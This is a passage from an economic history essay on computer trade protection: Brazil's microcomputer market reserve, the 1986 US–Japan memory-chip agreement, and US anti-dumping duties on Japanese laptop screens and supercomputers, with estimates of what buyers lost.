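P is a model's price, T is the effect of the quarter in which it was on sale, and A is the effect of its age. The X terms are features such as memory and disk capacity, and each β measures how strongly a feature affects the price. Other terms cover features that a machine either has or lacks, such as a monitor or a 16-bit processor. Doubling the memory raised a machine's price by about 28 percent, and having a 16-bit processor instead of an 8-bit one raised it by about as much. With these differences accounted for, T shows how fast the price of a given amount of computing fell.

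The dollar price of equivalent computers in Brazil fell quickly, by about 4.6 percent a quarter between 1984 and 1990. Luzio and Greenstein compared Brazilian prices with those in a similar study of American microcomputers by the economists Ernst Berndt and Zvi Griliches, to find how many years earlier American buyers had paid the same price for an equivalent machine. In 1985, for example, Brazilian computers offered about the same value for money as American ones had in mid-1981.

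The published version of the study, Luzio and Greenstein (1995), put the technology lag, measured by price and performance together, at three to five years for most of the period. Beck reports that standard microcomputer equipment reached Brazil only one to two years after it appeared abroad, so much of the lag came from the high price of machines already available in Brazil.

### From a lag to a price

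A lag in years can be converted into a price. Suppose the world price of a given level of performance falls by the same factor every year, so that last year's price was g times this year's. A supplier that lags one year still charges last year's price, or g times the current one, and a supplier that lags L years charges about g^L times the current world price.

Brazil's price decline of 4.6 percent a quarter, or about 17 percent a year, makes g about 1.21. A three-year lag then means a price about 1.8 times the world price, and a five-year lag about 2.6 times. These multiples are probably too low, because Luzio and Greenstein found that foreign computers improved faster than Brazilian ones.

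By the same formula, a lag costs buyers more in an industry where prices fall quickly. If the world price fell by 3 percent a year, a supplier three years behind would charge about 10 percent more than the world price. If it halved every year, the same supplier would charge eight times the world price.

Direct estimates of the Brazilian markup vary widely. The 1993 draft of the study put it at 70 to 100 percent for similar models, which fits a lag of three to four years. But its yearly figures show the markup falling from 87 percent in 1984 to 27 percent in 1988, which is hard to reconcile with a lag that grew to more than five years by 1990. The government froze the exchange rate twice in the late 1980s, which distorted the dollar prices.

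Other sources disagree even more about the markup. In Beck's figures, a legal PC cost more than three times the American price. *Brazil Meets the Global Challenge* (Tigre and Botelho, 1999) cites an estimate that by 1989 Brazilian microcomputers cost only 15 percent more than those in Britain and France, although Europeans also paid more than Americans. There is good evidence that buyers paid extra throughout the period, but the size of the markup in any one year is uncertain.

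### What buyers lost

Luzio and Greenstein also estimated the buyer surplus that Brazilians gave up because they could not buy at American prices. The draft has the calculation for each year from 1984 to 1988, which follows this formula:

loss = k × S × (1 + ½ × e × k)

S is spending on legal microcomputers, and k is the fraction by which the price would have fallen in an open market. The term e measures how strongly buyers respond to price. Luzio and Greenstein set it at about 1.5, so a 1 percent price cut raises sales by about 1.5 percent.

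Brazilians spent $126.5 million on computers in 1984. Without the ban, the price would have been 46.6 percent lower, saving them $59 million on the machines they bought. The lower price would also have led to more purchases, which would have benefited buyers by about another $21 million. The ban therefore cost buyers about $80 million in total.

The draft put the loss over the five years at $716 million, a third of all spending on legal machines. The published article gives a more cautious estimate of nearly 20 percent of domestic spending on microcomputers. A three-year lag at the rates used above would mean a loss of more than half of spending, so either the published estimate is much too low or legal buyers paid less extra than the lag implies.

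Luzio and Greenstein's draft estimate was a third, which they considered a lower bound. It left out the benefit of having more models to choose from and the long-run gains to firms that would have invested differently with better computers. It also covered only legal sales, so it did not count the extra third people paid smugglers.

Some of the loss went to Brazilian computer makers as excess profit, but Luzio and Greenstein could not say how much because they had no data on the makers' costs. Much of the loss was probably waste. Transistors, capacitors and picture tubes from the few Brazilian suppliers cost two to five times the international price, so a computer maker could charge high prices without earning much.

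### Industries that used computers

The reserve harmed downstream users most when SEI extended it to equipment that exporters needed. In the 1980s SEI also tried to reserve the market for car electronics. Car makers objected that no Brazilian supplier could meet their needs and that their exports would suffer, and SEI gave way. Exporters that used computer-controlled machine tools had similar complaints.

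In late 1987 the industrial federation of São Paulo state, whose members produced about half of Brazil's output, sided with the users. It said it supported the policy but asked for faster import licences, fewer products under SEI's control and freer access to foreign technology. It warned that restricting such technology could leave all of Brazilian industry behind.

Researchers have not measured how much productivity these firms lost, but a study of the years after repeal gives a hint of how the ban affected work. *Understanding demand for skills after technological trade liberalization* (Funchal and Soares Junior, 2013) compared industries and occupations that used computers heavily with those that used them less. After the ban ended, the heavy users shifted more towards non-routine tasks, such as planning and negotiating, as opposed to routine tasks that a computer can take over.

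The result held when Funchal and Soares Junior allowed for general tariff cuts, rising education and the growing share of women in the workforce, according to *Trade Liberalization Enhances Economic Growth*, a summary by the Washington think tank ITIF. But they measured computer use in 2002, long after the market opened, so industries that reorganised for other reasons may have bought more computers as a result. Very high inflation also ended in 1994, which made it easier for companies to plan investments.

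The national figures only partly fit the theory. Soares Junior and Funchal (2016), in *Mudanças na demanda por diferentes tipos de atividades no mercado de trabalho*, calculated that routine manual tasks fell from 39.8 percent of all work in 1985 to 23.4 percent in 2002, while analytical tasks rose from 7 to 14 percent. But routine office tasks, which computers should have replaced, rose from 25.6 to 38.7 percent. The evidence suggests that the ban delayed a change in how Brazilians worked, but it does not show how much output Brazil lost as a result. ITIF's conclusion that opening the market is the best way to build a domestic technology sector goes well beyond this evidence.

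### The case for the defence

Defenders of the reserve mainly credit it with building a skilled workforce. The Brazilian computer industry employed just over 4,000 university graduates in 1979 and 24,000 in 1989. Tigre and Botelho argue that these engineers later helped the internet spread quickly in Brazil, because many who had designed hardware in the 1980s moved into internet businesses. An open market would also have needed trained people, though perhaps more to sell and adapt foreign products than to design new ones. The number of graduates in the industry kept growing after the reserve ended.

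Banking technology is the best example of a lasting success. Brazil's banks had thousands of distant branches to connect, and they needed to process payments fast because prices were rising daily. They bought from Brazilian computer firms and invested in them.

Itautec, a subsidiary of the banking group Itaú, entered the industry in 1979 because of the reserve. It built internationally competitive cash machines and banking software, and by 2001 it was exporting cash machines to the United States and Europe. Inflation and the country's size would have led banks to automate anyway, but without the reserve they would probably have bought more of the technology from abroad.

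The American company AT&T had refused to license its Unix operating system to Brazilian firms, so Cobra, the state-backed computer company, had 50 software engineers spend six years building a compatible one. Cobra finished the system in 1989 but lost money on it, especially after Brazil allowed Unix itself into the country.

Even the largest Brazilian makers produced too few machines to match foreign firms' costs. Hundreds of firms shared a market much smaller than the American one, and none could export enough to make up the difference because their prices were too high.

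### How the reserve ended

The most visible pressure came from the United States, but it did not end the reserve. On 7 September 1985, Brazil's independence day, President Reagan announced an investigation under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows the president to retaliate against unfair trade practices. Beck argues that he did this mainly to calm a Congress angry about the trade deficit. American computer companies had not asked for the investigation. IBM did not want to risk its profitable mainframe business in Brazil, and no American firm answered the US government's request for written evidence.

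The dispute grew worse in 1987, when SEI refused to let Microsoft license its MS-DOS operating system in Brazil. SEI refused because Scopus, a Brazilian company, had an equivalent, although Scopus admitted copying parts of MS-DOS. In November Reagan announced 100 percent tariffs on 66 Brazilian products, from orange juice to aircraft, to recover an estimated $105 million in lost American sales. Brazil then passed a law protecting software copyright and allowed in a newer version of MS-DOS, and in February 1988 Washington suspended the tariffs.

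Foreign pressure won better terms for particular companies, but the market reserve stayed in place. The pressure may even have helped the policy's supporters, since no Brazilian president could easily be seen giving in to Washington.

Support for the policy inside Brazil was weakening for other reasons. A recession in 1986 and 1987 left many computer makers in debt, and some looked for foreign partners. Hewlett-Packard got around the ownership rules by forming a joint company with the Brazilian banking group Iochpe. Iochpe held all the shares, and Hewlett-Packard held convertible debt equal to half the company's capital. Brazilian firms with such partners had less reason to keep foreigners out. Colonel Edison Dytz, who helped design the 1984 law, became a critic in 1987, and Seward describes doubts even in the trade press that had championed the policy.

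Fernando Collor campaigned for president on a promise to phase out the reserve and took office in March 1990. In October 1991 Congress passed a new law that abolished SEI and removed the restrictions on foreign companies. It took effect in October 1992, when the 1984 law was due to expire anyway. The tariff on finished computers fell from 50 percent to 40 percent that month and to 35 percent in July 1993.

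Before the law changed, many buyers postponed purchases in the hope of getting foreign machines, and Brazilian makers cut prices and dropped inefficient products. After 1990 prices fell by about 15 percent a quarter in dollars, three times as fast as before. Part of this was due to the falling currency, but in inflation-adjusted Brazilian money the decline still sped up from 6.6 to 9.4 percent a quarter. The technology lag shrank from more than five years to four. The threat of competition seems to have narrowed the lag more in two years than protection had in the preceding years, although firms that were closing down may simply have been clearing their stock.

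### What happened to the local firms

Brazil had more than 60 hardware companies in the early 1990s, but only six remained by August 1994, all but one with foreign partners, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Foreign Firms Flood Market, Making Local Industry Reel*. Paulo Tigre, an economist in Rio de Janeiro, told the newspaper that the industry had lost more than 55 percent of its jobs. Beck reports a smaller drop in jobs of 30 percent between 1989 and 1992, and 50 percent at Brazilian-owned firms. Spending on research and development fell by 67 percent over the same three years. Brazil was also in a severe recession, so opening the market to foreign computers did not cause all of these losses.

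Foreign companies bought several of the firms that the reserve had protected. By 1993 the American computer maker Digital owned 83 percent of Elebra. IBM started a joint venture with SID, another large Brazilian maker, as a minority partner and later raised its share to 70 percent. Itautec stayed independent and made deals with IBM, Microsoft and Intel. In 1997 it had 6.8 percent of the Brazilian market for branded PCs, second to the American company Compaq, which had 10.4 percent.

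Tariffs and taxes on imports stayed high after the opening. In 1994 they added about 70 percent to the price of a foreign-made PC, so IBM, Compaq and others assembled machines in Brazil. PC prices halved between 1992 and 1996, partly because they were falling everywhere. Smuggling continued after the reserve ended, because smugglers paid no taxes. In 1997 smuggled PCs and those that small workshops assembled from smuggled parts still made up about a third of the market.

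## The United States–Japan agreement on memory chips, 1986 to 1996

From 1986, the United States made Japanese manufacturers charge more for the memory chips they sold there, whereas Brazil kept foreign computers out. American chip makers had asked for help against cheap imports, but most of the extra profit went to foreign chip makers.

The dispute concerned DRAMs (dynamic random access memories), which hold the data a computer is working on, and EPROMs (erasable programmable read-only memories), which store data more permanently. DRAMs come in generations named after their capacity, such as the 64K chip of 1979, the 256K of 1982 and the 1M of 1985. One company's DRAM can replace another's almost perfectly, so buyers care mostly about price.

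### Falling prices and charges of dumping

American companies introduced the first widely used DRAM in 1970 and had about 70 percent of the world market in 1978. By 1986 they had 20 percent and Japanese companies had 75 percent. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) gives several reasons for the change. Japanese makers spent about 28 percent of their sales on factories and equipment between 1978 and 1985, compared with 16 percent for American makers, and close ties to banks let the Japanese companies keep building through recessions. In 1981 the computer maker Hewlett-Packard reported that Japanese chips also had far fewer defects. Direct help from the Japanese government was modest, at about $200 million over four years for the joint chip research programme of the late 1970s.

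Then computer sales slowed. Between early 1984 and the middle of 1985, the price of a 64K DRAM fell from about $3.00 to $0.75, and the price of a 256K DRAM fell from $31 to $3. Japanese companies lost money too, and their share of the American market was shrinking. A US government working group attributed three-quarters of the American companies' lost revenue to weak demand.

American chip makers nevertheless blamed Japan. In June 1985 their lobby, the Semiconductor Industry Association, filed a complaint that Japan kept foreign chips out of its home market. It filed under Section 301, the law that Reagan used against Brazil that year. Micron, a small company in Idaho, complained of dumping, which means selling abroad below the home price or below cost. Intel and two other companies followed with a case on EPROMs, and in December the Commerce Department opened its own case on DRAMs of 256K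 and above. The department calculated that duties of 20 to 109 percent would be needed to offset the gap between the prices of Japanese DRAMs and their fair value.

Selling below cost does not prove that a company is trying to drive out its rivals, especially in the chip industry. Chip makers produce fewer defective chips as they gain experience, and by the industry's rule of thumb the cost per chip falls by 28 percent each time total output doubles. If a chip costs $10 after the first million, it will cost $7.20 after two million and $3.73 after eight million. A company that expects its costs to fall this way will sell below its current cost to win early sales.

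In *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy*, Kenneth Flamm (1993) simulated the market for 1M DRAMs under ordinary competition. Simulated prices were below full average cost for about the first third of the chip's commercial life. The House committees complain that Chinese AI developers sell at a loss, and there too a low price could be either an attack on rivals or normal for a new product.

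### What Japan agreed to

The two governments settled on 30 July 1986, just before the Commerce Department's final rulings, and signed the agreement on 2 September. The department suspended its cases on EPROMs and the larger DRAMs. In return, each Japanese company agreed not to sell in the United States below a minimum price, which the department recalculated every quarter from that company's costs. MITI, the Japanese industry ministry, also agreed to monitor export prices elsewhere. Otherwise American companies would have faced the same low prices in every other market, and American computer makers would have paid more for chips than their foreign competitors.

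The minimum prices relied on cost data about two quarters old, so they tended to be too high in an industry where costs fell quickly. By late September 1986 the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled.

The other half of the agreement concerned Japan's own market, where foreign companies had 8.5 percent of chip sales. In a secret letter, Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that this share would rise to slightly above 20 percent in five years, and said it thought this was possible. Washington treated the letter as a promise, but Tokyo denied that it was one. The Americans could not quote the letter in public because it was secret.

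MITI could not directly make companies raise prices, so it pressed them to cut production. It issued production forecasts and could delay export licences for companies that ignored them. Many companies evaded the controls at first. Traders reportedly bought chips cheaply in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them across the American border by car. A car boot holds about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 a chip was worth more than $40,000 a trip.

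On 17 April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese laptops, desktop computers, televisions and power tools. The tariffs on $135 million of these goods were a response to continued low prices for Japanese chips in other countries, and those on the other $165 million were a response to the lack of progress in opening Japan's market. Japanese chipmakers then followed MITI's instructions more closely, and by November Washington had lifted the tariffs imposed over low prices.

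### Why a minimum price works like a cartel

A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to produce less and charge more. Cartels often break up because each member can gain by undercutting the others. In September 1981, for example, the Japanese companies NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu froze their output of 64K DRAMs to stop prices falling. The attempt failed when two smaller rivals, Oki and Mitsubishi, increased theirs.

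A government minimum price prevents undercutting because selling for less breaks the rules. MITI also gave each company guidance on roughly how much to cut output, and the statistics it collected made cheating easier to spot.

Suppose that Japanese companies sell American buyers 100 million chips a year at $2 each, which is what the chips cost to make, including a normal profit. A minimum price of $3 then reduces sales to 80 million. The sellers earn an extra $1 on each chip, or $80 million in rent. Buyers lose that $80 million plus about $10 million, the net benefit they would have had from the 20 million chips they no longer buy. An import duty of $1 would have raised the price by the same amount, but the US Treasury would have collected the $80 million instead of the sellers.

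The waste is greater when companies cut their costs by gaining production experience, because lower output also keeps costs higher. If this keeps the cost of making each chip at $2.25, the sellers' rent falls to $60 million while buyers still lose $90 million. Flamm simulated a complete cartel in 1M DRAMs that formed after the companies had built their factories. In the simulation, buyers lost $31.5 billion over five years and producers gained only $4.5 billion, because idle factories and slower learning used up much of the potential profit. He regarded such figures as an upper limit.

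Whether the Japanese companies formed a cartel is less certain. Flamm found that before 1986 their joint production cuts had held only when politicians or officials pressed for them. In 1982, after American complaints about low prices, MITI urged restraint and American prices for 64K DRAMs doubled. The US Justice Department then investigated the companies for price fixing, and a spokesman for one of them asked whether they were being accused of dumping or of forming a cartel.

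There is stronger evidence of a cartel from 1989, when demand was weakening and MITI had formally given up production controls, but the companies cut output and prices stayed above the official minimums. Flamm interviewed someone who had attended meetings where managers from the major companies compared printouts of each other's output and capacity. Richard Baldwin, in *The US-Japan Semiconductor Arrangement*, also concluded that the price floor had led to a cartel. Richard Gilbert, an economist who discussed Flamm's paper, saw no evidence of one and thought prices had risen because export limits coincided with a boom in personal computers. But even in Gilbert's account, the agreement helped make chips more expensive.

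### What buyers paid

DRAM prices normally fall quickly, but the price of a 256K chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Long-term contract prices in Japan hardly changed. Buyers without contracts did worst, because prices for immediate delivery roughly quadrupled in the first months of 1988.

Irwin attributes the price rise mainly to demand from computer makers and to the production cuts, which by then had also reduced investment in new factories. The official minimum prices did not directly cause the rise at this stage, because market prices were well above them from late 1987 to late 1989. The agreement caused harm by leaving the industry with too little capacity when demand returned.

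EPROMs also had official minimum prices, but their prices did not jump in a similar way. American companies had never left that market, so Japanese producers had much less power to create a shortage.

Market analysts estimated that Japanese companies made $1.2 billion in profit on 1M DRAMs in 1988 alone. Irwin also cites a rough calculation by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that American buyers lost about $1.2 billion from the policy, while American chip makers gained $260 million and foreign ones $835 million. The policy added about 2,300 jobs at American chip makers, so buyers lost more than $500,000 for each job added.

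Computer makers were the main users of the chips. Chips made up 15 percent of the value of American computer output in 1986, up from 6.4 percent four years earlier. Flamm estimated that the higher prices added more than $100 to the cost of a $600 personal computer, according to Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*. Japanese computer makers could buy chips at home, where the minimum prices did not apply. Baldwin (1994) therefore concluded in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that the price floor harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. Irwin cites a rough estimate that for every job the agreement saved in DRAMs, one was lost in American computer manufacturing.

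The computer makers took years to organise because their trade association included chip makers. In 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem set up a separate lobby, the Computer Systems Policy Project. American trade officials told it to agree on a position with the chip makers' association. In October 1990 the two groups proposed dropping the minimum prices and keeping the 20 percent target.

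The renewed agreement of June 1991 moved the target from the secret letter into the published text, which stated that the target was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". Washington also lifted the remaining $165 million in tariffs. The agreement expired on 31 July 1996, according to Wikiwand's *1986 U.S.–Japan Semiconductor Agreement*.

### Which American companies returned to DRAMs

Intel, AMD, Motorola and National Semiconductor stopped making DRAMs in the 1985 slump, and Mostek went bankrupt. Only Texas Instruments and Micron still made them for sale to other companies, while IBM and AT&T made them for their own use. Irwin found that none of the companies that had left returned after the agreement.

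Some American companies sold foreign chips instead of making their own. In August 1986 Motorola arranged to buy partly finished chips from Toshiba and assemble them in Malaysia, which avoided the minimum prices. Intel sold its own brand of 1M DRAMs, which Samsung is believed to have made. IBM began selling its DRAMs to other companies in 1992, but it had never stopped making them.

The most serious attempt to return to the memory chip market was U.S. Memories, a joint venture that Intel, AMD, Hewlett-Packard and three other companies launched in June 1989 with IBM's support. By January 1990 there was a glut of memory chips, and the venture collapsed when Apple, Sun Microsystems and other large buyers would not commit to buying from it.

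Flamm's analysis suggests why high prices might not have been enough to bring companies back. If a newcomer with somewhat higher costs than the Japanese producers builds a factory, the extra supply may break up the cartel and push prices below the newcomer's costs. It may therefore have no way to share in the profits that the others are making. Buyers as a group would gain from its entry, but each would prefer the others to pay for it.

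The two American companies that had stayed in the DRAM business did very well. Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988, and DRAMs provided up to 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988. Texas Instruments had been reluctant to confront Japan, and its Japanese subsidiary was reportedly among the least willing to cut output.

### Samsung's opportunity

Samsung had entered the business before the agreement, developing its first 64K DRAM in 1983, according to Asia Business Daily's *History of D-RAM, the Hero of Korea's Semiconductor Miracle*. The minimum prices and MITI's production guidance did not apply to Korean companies. When demand recovered, they could expand production and sell at prices that Japanese restraint helped keep high.

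Flamm's figures show how fast the Korean companies grew. They made 2 percent of the world's 1M DRAMs in 1987 and 15 percent in 1989. Their share of the older 64K chips rose from 10 to 45 percent between 1986 and 1989, partly because Japanese companies were moving to newer generations. Shin (2015) notes that Samsung became the largest memory-chip company in 1993 and that South Korea passed Japan as the leading country in 1999. Samsung and SK hynix, another Korean company, are still the top two DRAM makers, according to the Korean Cultural Center (2026).

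Irwin says higher prices sped up the entry of Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, but he does not estimate by how much. Samsung's own investment would probably have made it a major producer eventually, so the agreement most likely helped the company by giving it several profitable years early on.

Micron then used the dumping law again, this time against the Korean companies. In 1992 the Commerce Department's preliminary calculation, based on Micron's information, put Samsung's dumping margin at 87.4 percent. Once the department had Samsung's own cost data, the figure fell to 0.74 percent.

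### Did the agreement help American chip makers recover?

By 1996 American chip makers were thriving. The Clinton administration and some members of Congress credited the agreement with helping save the industry. *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* (Johnson 1996) rejected that claim. The agreement's defenders have some good evidence. American EPROM makers stayed in business, and after an early ruling in the EPROM case, Intel reportedly raised its prices by an average of 25 percent and Japanese companies followed. The share prices of American chip makers also rose unusually on several days in 1986 and 1987 when the governments announced major steps in the dispute.

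The agreement's clearest success was in Japan's market, where the foreign share rose from 8.5 percent before the agreement to 13.4 percent in early 1991 and 20.2 percent at the end of 1992, although it fell back to about 18 percent the next year. Some critics thought that Japanese customers had begun to want more of the products in which American companies specialised, such as processors. But Flamm found in *Mismanaged Trade* that American sales had risen for every type of chip. Jeffrey Hart, in "Flawed Policy", his review of the book for *Issues in Science and Technology*, still thought that better American manufacturing might explain the gains. The agreement probably caused at least part of the increase, because MITI pressed Japanese companies to buy foreign chips and American companies expanded their sales efforts in Japan.

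Defenders also said that the agreement gave American companies time to recover. An article in Tech Monitor argued that Japanese practices had threatened the whole electronics industry. If Texas Instruments and Micron had also stopped making DRAMs, American buyers would have depended even more on Japanese companies. Flamm's simulation gives this argument some support, because it implies that American buyers would gain from paying about $2 billion a year to prevent a full cartel. But the risk of a cartel is a reason to subsidise a rival producer or enforce competition law, rather than to set minimum prices and production limits, which made it easier for the Japanese companies to coordinate.

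Most of the American recovery took place in products other than memory chips, and Intel was the outstanding success. Growth in memory chips slowed from almost 15 percent a year in 1984–88 to about 7 percent in 1988–92, while the market for processors and similar chips grew by more than 20 percent a year. Processors depend more on original design than memory chips do, so competitors cannot easily replace them and profits are higher.

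Other policies may also have helped. Congress outlawed the copying of chip designs in 1984, and from 1988 the Defense Department gave $100 million a year to Sematech, an industry consortium that worked on manufacturing methods. The government was also trying to bring down the dollar, whose high value had hurt American exporters.

Irwin thinks Japanese competition in DRAMs pushed American companies towards these more profitable products. If he is right, protecting DRAMs sooner might have slowed the move. In a similar earlier case, American companies asked in 1959 for quotas on cheap Japanese transistors on national security grounds, and the government eventually refused. By then American companies had developed the integrated circuit, which soon made those transistors obsolete.

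## American duties on Japanese flat screens and supercomputers, 1991 to 2001

American computer makers had already paid more for memory chips under the 1986 agreement with Japan. In 1991 the US government put a duty of more than 60 percent on the Japanese screens they needed for their best laptops. In 1997 it put duties of up to 454 percent on Japanese supercomputers that American climate scientists wanted to use. Both sets of duties ended within four years, and in both cases much of the harm fell on Americans who needed the product for their work.

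The duties on Japanese flat screens and supercomputers were both anti-dumping duties. When American producers complain of dumping, the Commerce Department estimates how far the foreign company's American prices are below fair value, and the US International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency, decides whether the imports have injured the American industry or threaten to. If Commerce finds dumping and the Commission finds injury or a threat of it, importers pay a duty equal to the price gap. Neither agency has to weigh the cost to American buyers.

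### Screens for laptops

An active-matrix screen has a tiny switch, usually a transistor, at each dot of the picture. American laboratories invented the technology, but their parent companies did not put it into mass production. Westinghouse, which had gone furthest, closed its programme in 1979. The engineer who had led it started Panelvision, which in 1984 became the first American firm to sell active-matrix screens. Panelvision raised $13 million, too little to build a large factory, and its owners sold it in 1985, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Flat Panel Displays in Perspective* (1995), a study for Congress. Japanese firms had meanwhile learned to make simple screens for calculators and moved on to harder ones. When portable computers became popular around 1990, the Japanese firms won nearly all the screen business.

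A group of small American display makers filed a dumping complaint. Only one, OIS Optical Imaging Systems, regularly made active-matrix screens, and it made them in small numbers. Most of the others made plasma screens or electroluminescent ones, in which a solid material glows when a current passes through it. The US International Trade Commission treated all advanced flat screens as one product, so it counted these companies as part of the industry that Japanese active-matrix screens had injured. In August 1991 it found in their favour. The duty was more than 62 percent on active-matrix screens but 7 percent on electroluminescent ones.

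The U.S. International Trade Commission's reasoning resembled the infant-industry argument. According to its later summary in *Electroluminescent Flat Panel Displays From Japan* (2000), the American firms needed factories to win large orders, but could not raise money for factories without orders.

The duty applied only to screens imported separately, so a finished laptop with the same screen inside escaped it. Apple and other American companies arranged to build their laptops in Europe and Asia. The Japanese screen maker Hosiden had sent 60 percent of its $29 million of active-matrix exports to the United States in 1990, but it then stopped exporting them there and supplied the same customers at their foreign factories, Tech Monitor reported. Apple, IBM, Compaq and Tandy also joined the Japanese companies in challenging the Commission's decision in court (*Hosiden Corporation v. Advanced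 Display Manufacturers of America*, Federal Circuit, 1996).

The case may have brought some work to the United States. A week after the Commerce Department's preliminary ruling in February 1991, Sharp announced a $30 million screen plant in Washington state that would employ 250 people. Sharp denied any connection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sharp to Make Laptop Screens in U.S* (1991). Four years later the plant was mostly assembling foreign-made components.

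### How a duty on a part can drive out the factory that uses it

Invented but plausible figures illustrate the laptop makers' decision. Suppose a Japanese screen costs $1,000 and the duty on it is 60 percent. Other parts cost $1,200 everywhere. Assembly costs $300 in the United States and $350 abroad, including shipping.

| Cost per laptop | US assembly, no duty | US assembly, with duty | Assembly abroad |
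|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | $1,000 | $1,600 | $1,000 |
| Other parts | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Assembly and shipping | $300 | $300 | $350 |
| Total | $2,500 | $3,100 | $2,550 |

Without the duty, the company saves $50 a laptop by building in the United States, but with the duty it saves $550 by building abroad. An American factory could not match the foreign cost of $2,550 even with free labor, because the screen and other parts alone would cost it $2,800. The company therefore moves assembly abroad. American buyers pay perhaps $50 more for a laptop, but the larger loss is the $300 of assembly work on each machine.

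American screen makers gain very little from the 60 percent duty. A laptop company will build at home only if it can do so for $2,550 or less, which leaves at most $1,050 for the screen. That is only 5 percent more than a Japanese screen costs before duty. The Treasury collects nothing, because nobody imports the screens separately any more.

The government could have closed the gap by also charging duty on the screens inside imported laptops. American assembly would then have survived, but the laptops in the example would have cost American buyers about $600 more, and American-built machines would have been too expensive to sell abroad.

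A ban on foreign models would raise the same problem if it covered a model but not the products that other companies build with it. An American software company would have to pay for a more expensive model, while a foreign rival could use the banned one and sell the resulting product to Americans. Moving abroad would also be easier than it was for Apple, since a software company can rent servers there without building a factory. The Homeland Security order on DeepSeek avoids this problem, but only for purchases by civilian agencies.

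### The end of the screen duty

A court told the Commission to reconsider its decision, and in March 1993 the six commissioners split evenly on active-matrix screens, which was enough to keep the duty. Three months later the Commerce Department revoked the duty. By then OIS no longer supported it, but according to the Commission's history, the formal reason was that a review had found no remaining dumping.

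The duty had not produced a large American manufacturer. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment found no high-volume commercial plant in the United States. It estimated that a new active-matrix factory would cost at least $400 million, and that its owner would lose money at first while competing with Japanese firms that had two or three generations of experience. An investor would have had little reason to rely on a duty that the government could drop within two years. The case had also set display makers against computer makers, whose orders any new factory would have needed.

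The 7 percent duty on electroluminescent screens lasted much longer, with an interruption while the courts reviewed it. In 2000 the Commission voted to keep it for the benefit of Planar, the only remaining American producer. Those screens were used mainly in medical, industrial and military equipment, and no company as large as Apple or IBM had a strong reason to fight the duty.

### Supercomputers for climate science

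Climate modellers could not avoid a duty by moving a factory. A climate model divides the air and ocean into a grid of cells and repeatedly solves the same equations for every cell over centuries of simulated time. Vector supercomputers suit this work because each processor applies one operation to a long row of numbers and has a very fast link to memory. The American company Cray Research had long been the leading maker, but by the mid-1990s it faced strong competition from the Japanese companies NEC and Fujitsu.

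In May 1996 the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), a federally funded laboratory in Colorado, chose NEC to supply four vector machines over five years in a deal worth $35 million. Cray filed a dumping complaint in July, alleging that NEC would lose about $65 million on the deal to win a share of the American market. NEC's side replied that its machine was better value, and cited a NASA test in which it delivered three times the performance per dollar of Cray's T90, according to Nextgov's *Cray alleges dumping following $35M award to NEC* (1996). NCAR's director said the laboratory was "trying to get the best computer for the money".

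The complaint stopped the purchase before any duty took effect. NCAR extended its lease with Cray while the investigation went on. In August 1997 the Commerce Department ruled that the Japanese companies were dumping. Nine days later Neal Lane, director of the National Science Foundation, which funded the laboratory, announced that the foundation would not approve the deal (Lane (1997), in *Press Statement*). The final duties, published in the Federal Register (1997) that October, were 454 percent for NEC, 173.08 percent for Fujitsu and 313.54 percent for any other Japanese maker. An American laboratory buying a $10 million NEC machine would have owed another $45.4 million in duty. Christopher Dumler, an economist writing for the free-market Cato Institute, concluded that the duties had "effectively killed import competition" (Dumler (1997), in *Anti-dumping Laws Trash Supercomputer Competition*).

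The U.S. International Trade Commission had found only a threat of injury from Japanese supercomputers. It attributed the harm Cray had already suffered mainly to lower government spending after the Cold War, customers' switch to other kinds of supercomputer, and Cray's restructuring costs. A court asked the Commission to explain why Japanese imports in particular were a threat. In *Vector Supercomputers From Japan (Views on Remand)* (1999), three of the four commissioners who took part upheld the duties. They argued that Japanese imports had risen sharply from 1996 and that every lost sale mattered because a large machine sold for up to $40 million.

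### What climate modellers lost

American laboratories mostly turned to massively parallel computers, which divide the work among hundreds of ordinary processors. These machines were good at many tasks, but they ran climate models poorly. The National Research Council's *Improving the Effectiveness of U.S. Climate Modeling* (2001), a study by a panel of scientists, explains the difficulty with Amdahl's law. Some part of any program has to run one step after another, and extra processors do nothing to speed up that part. If s is the fraction of the running time that the sequential part takes on one processor, then N processors speed up the program by

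speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

With s at 1 percent, the program can never run more than 100 times faster, however many processors it uses.

The panel considered an ocean simulation that scientists wanted to finish overnight, which required 23 billion calculations a second. One vector processor managed about 1 billion on real climate programs and one ordinary processor about 0.05 billion, so the simulation had to run 23 times faster than on one vector processor, or 463 times faster than on one ordinary processor. If 1 percent of the work could not be split among processors, about 30 vector processors could do the job, but no number of ordinary ones could. If programmers cut that share to 0.1 percent, which was very hard to do, the job would need 24 vector processors or about 850 ordinary ones.

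Many American modellers therefore spent their time rewriting programs for the new machines. Most of the large and medium-sized centres the panel surveyed had already done so, and many said it had taken effort away from other research. A majority preferred vector machines, though some valued the cheaper memory and greater total power of parallel ones. The panel found that the "forced acceptance of a computational architecture ill-suited" to climate models was hindering American work.

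The panel also reported that most large American centres ran their models at about 20 billion calculations a second, while the European weather centre in Reading, England, had a Fujitsu machine that sustained 300 billion. The American climate models used grid cells about 300 kilometres wide, and the European forecasting model used cells 60 kilometres wide. The difference in cell size overstates the effect of the hardware, because a forecast covers days rather than the centuries of a climate run and can use a much finer grid on the same computer. The European centre's seasonal predictions, which are closer to climate work, used cells of about 130 kilometres.

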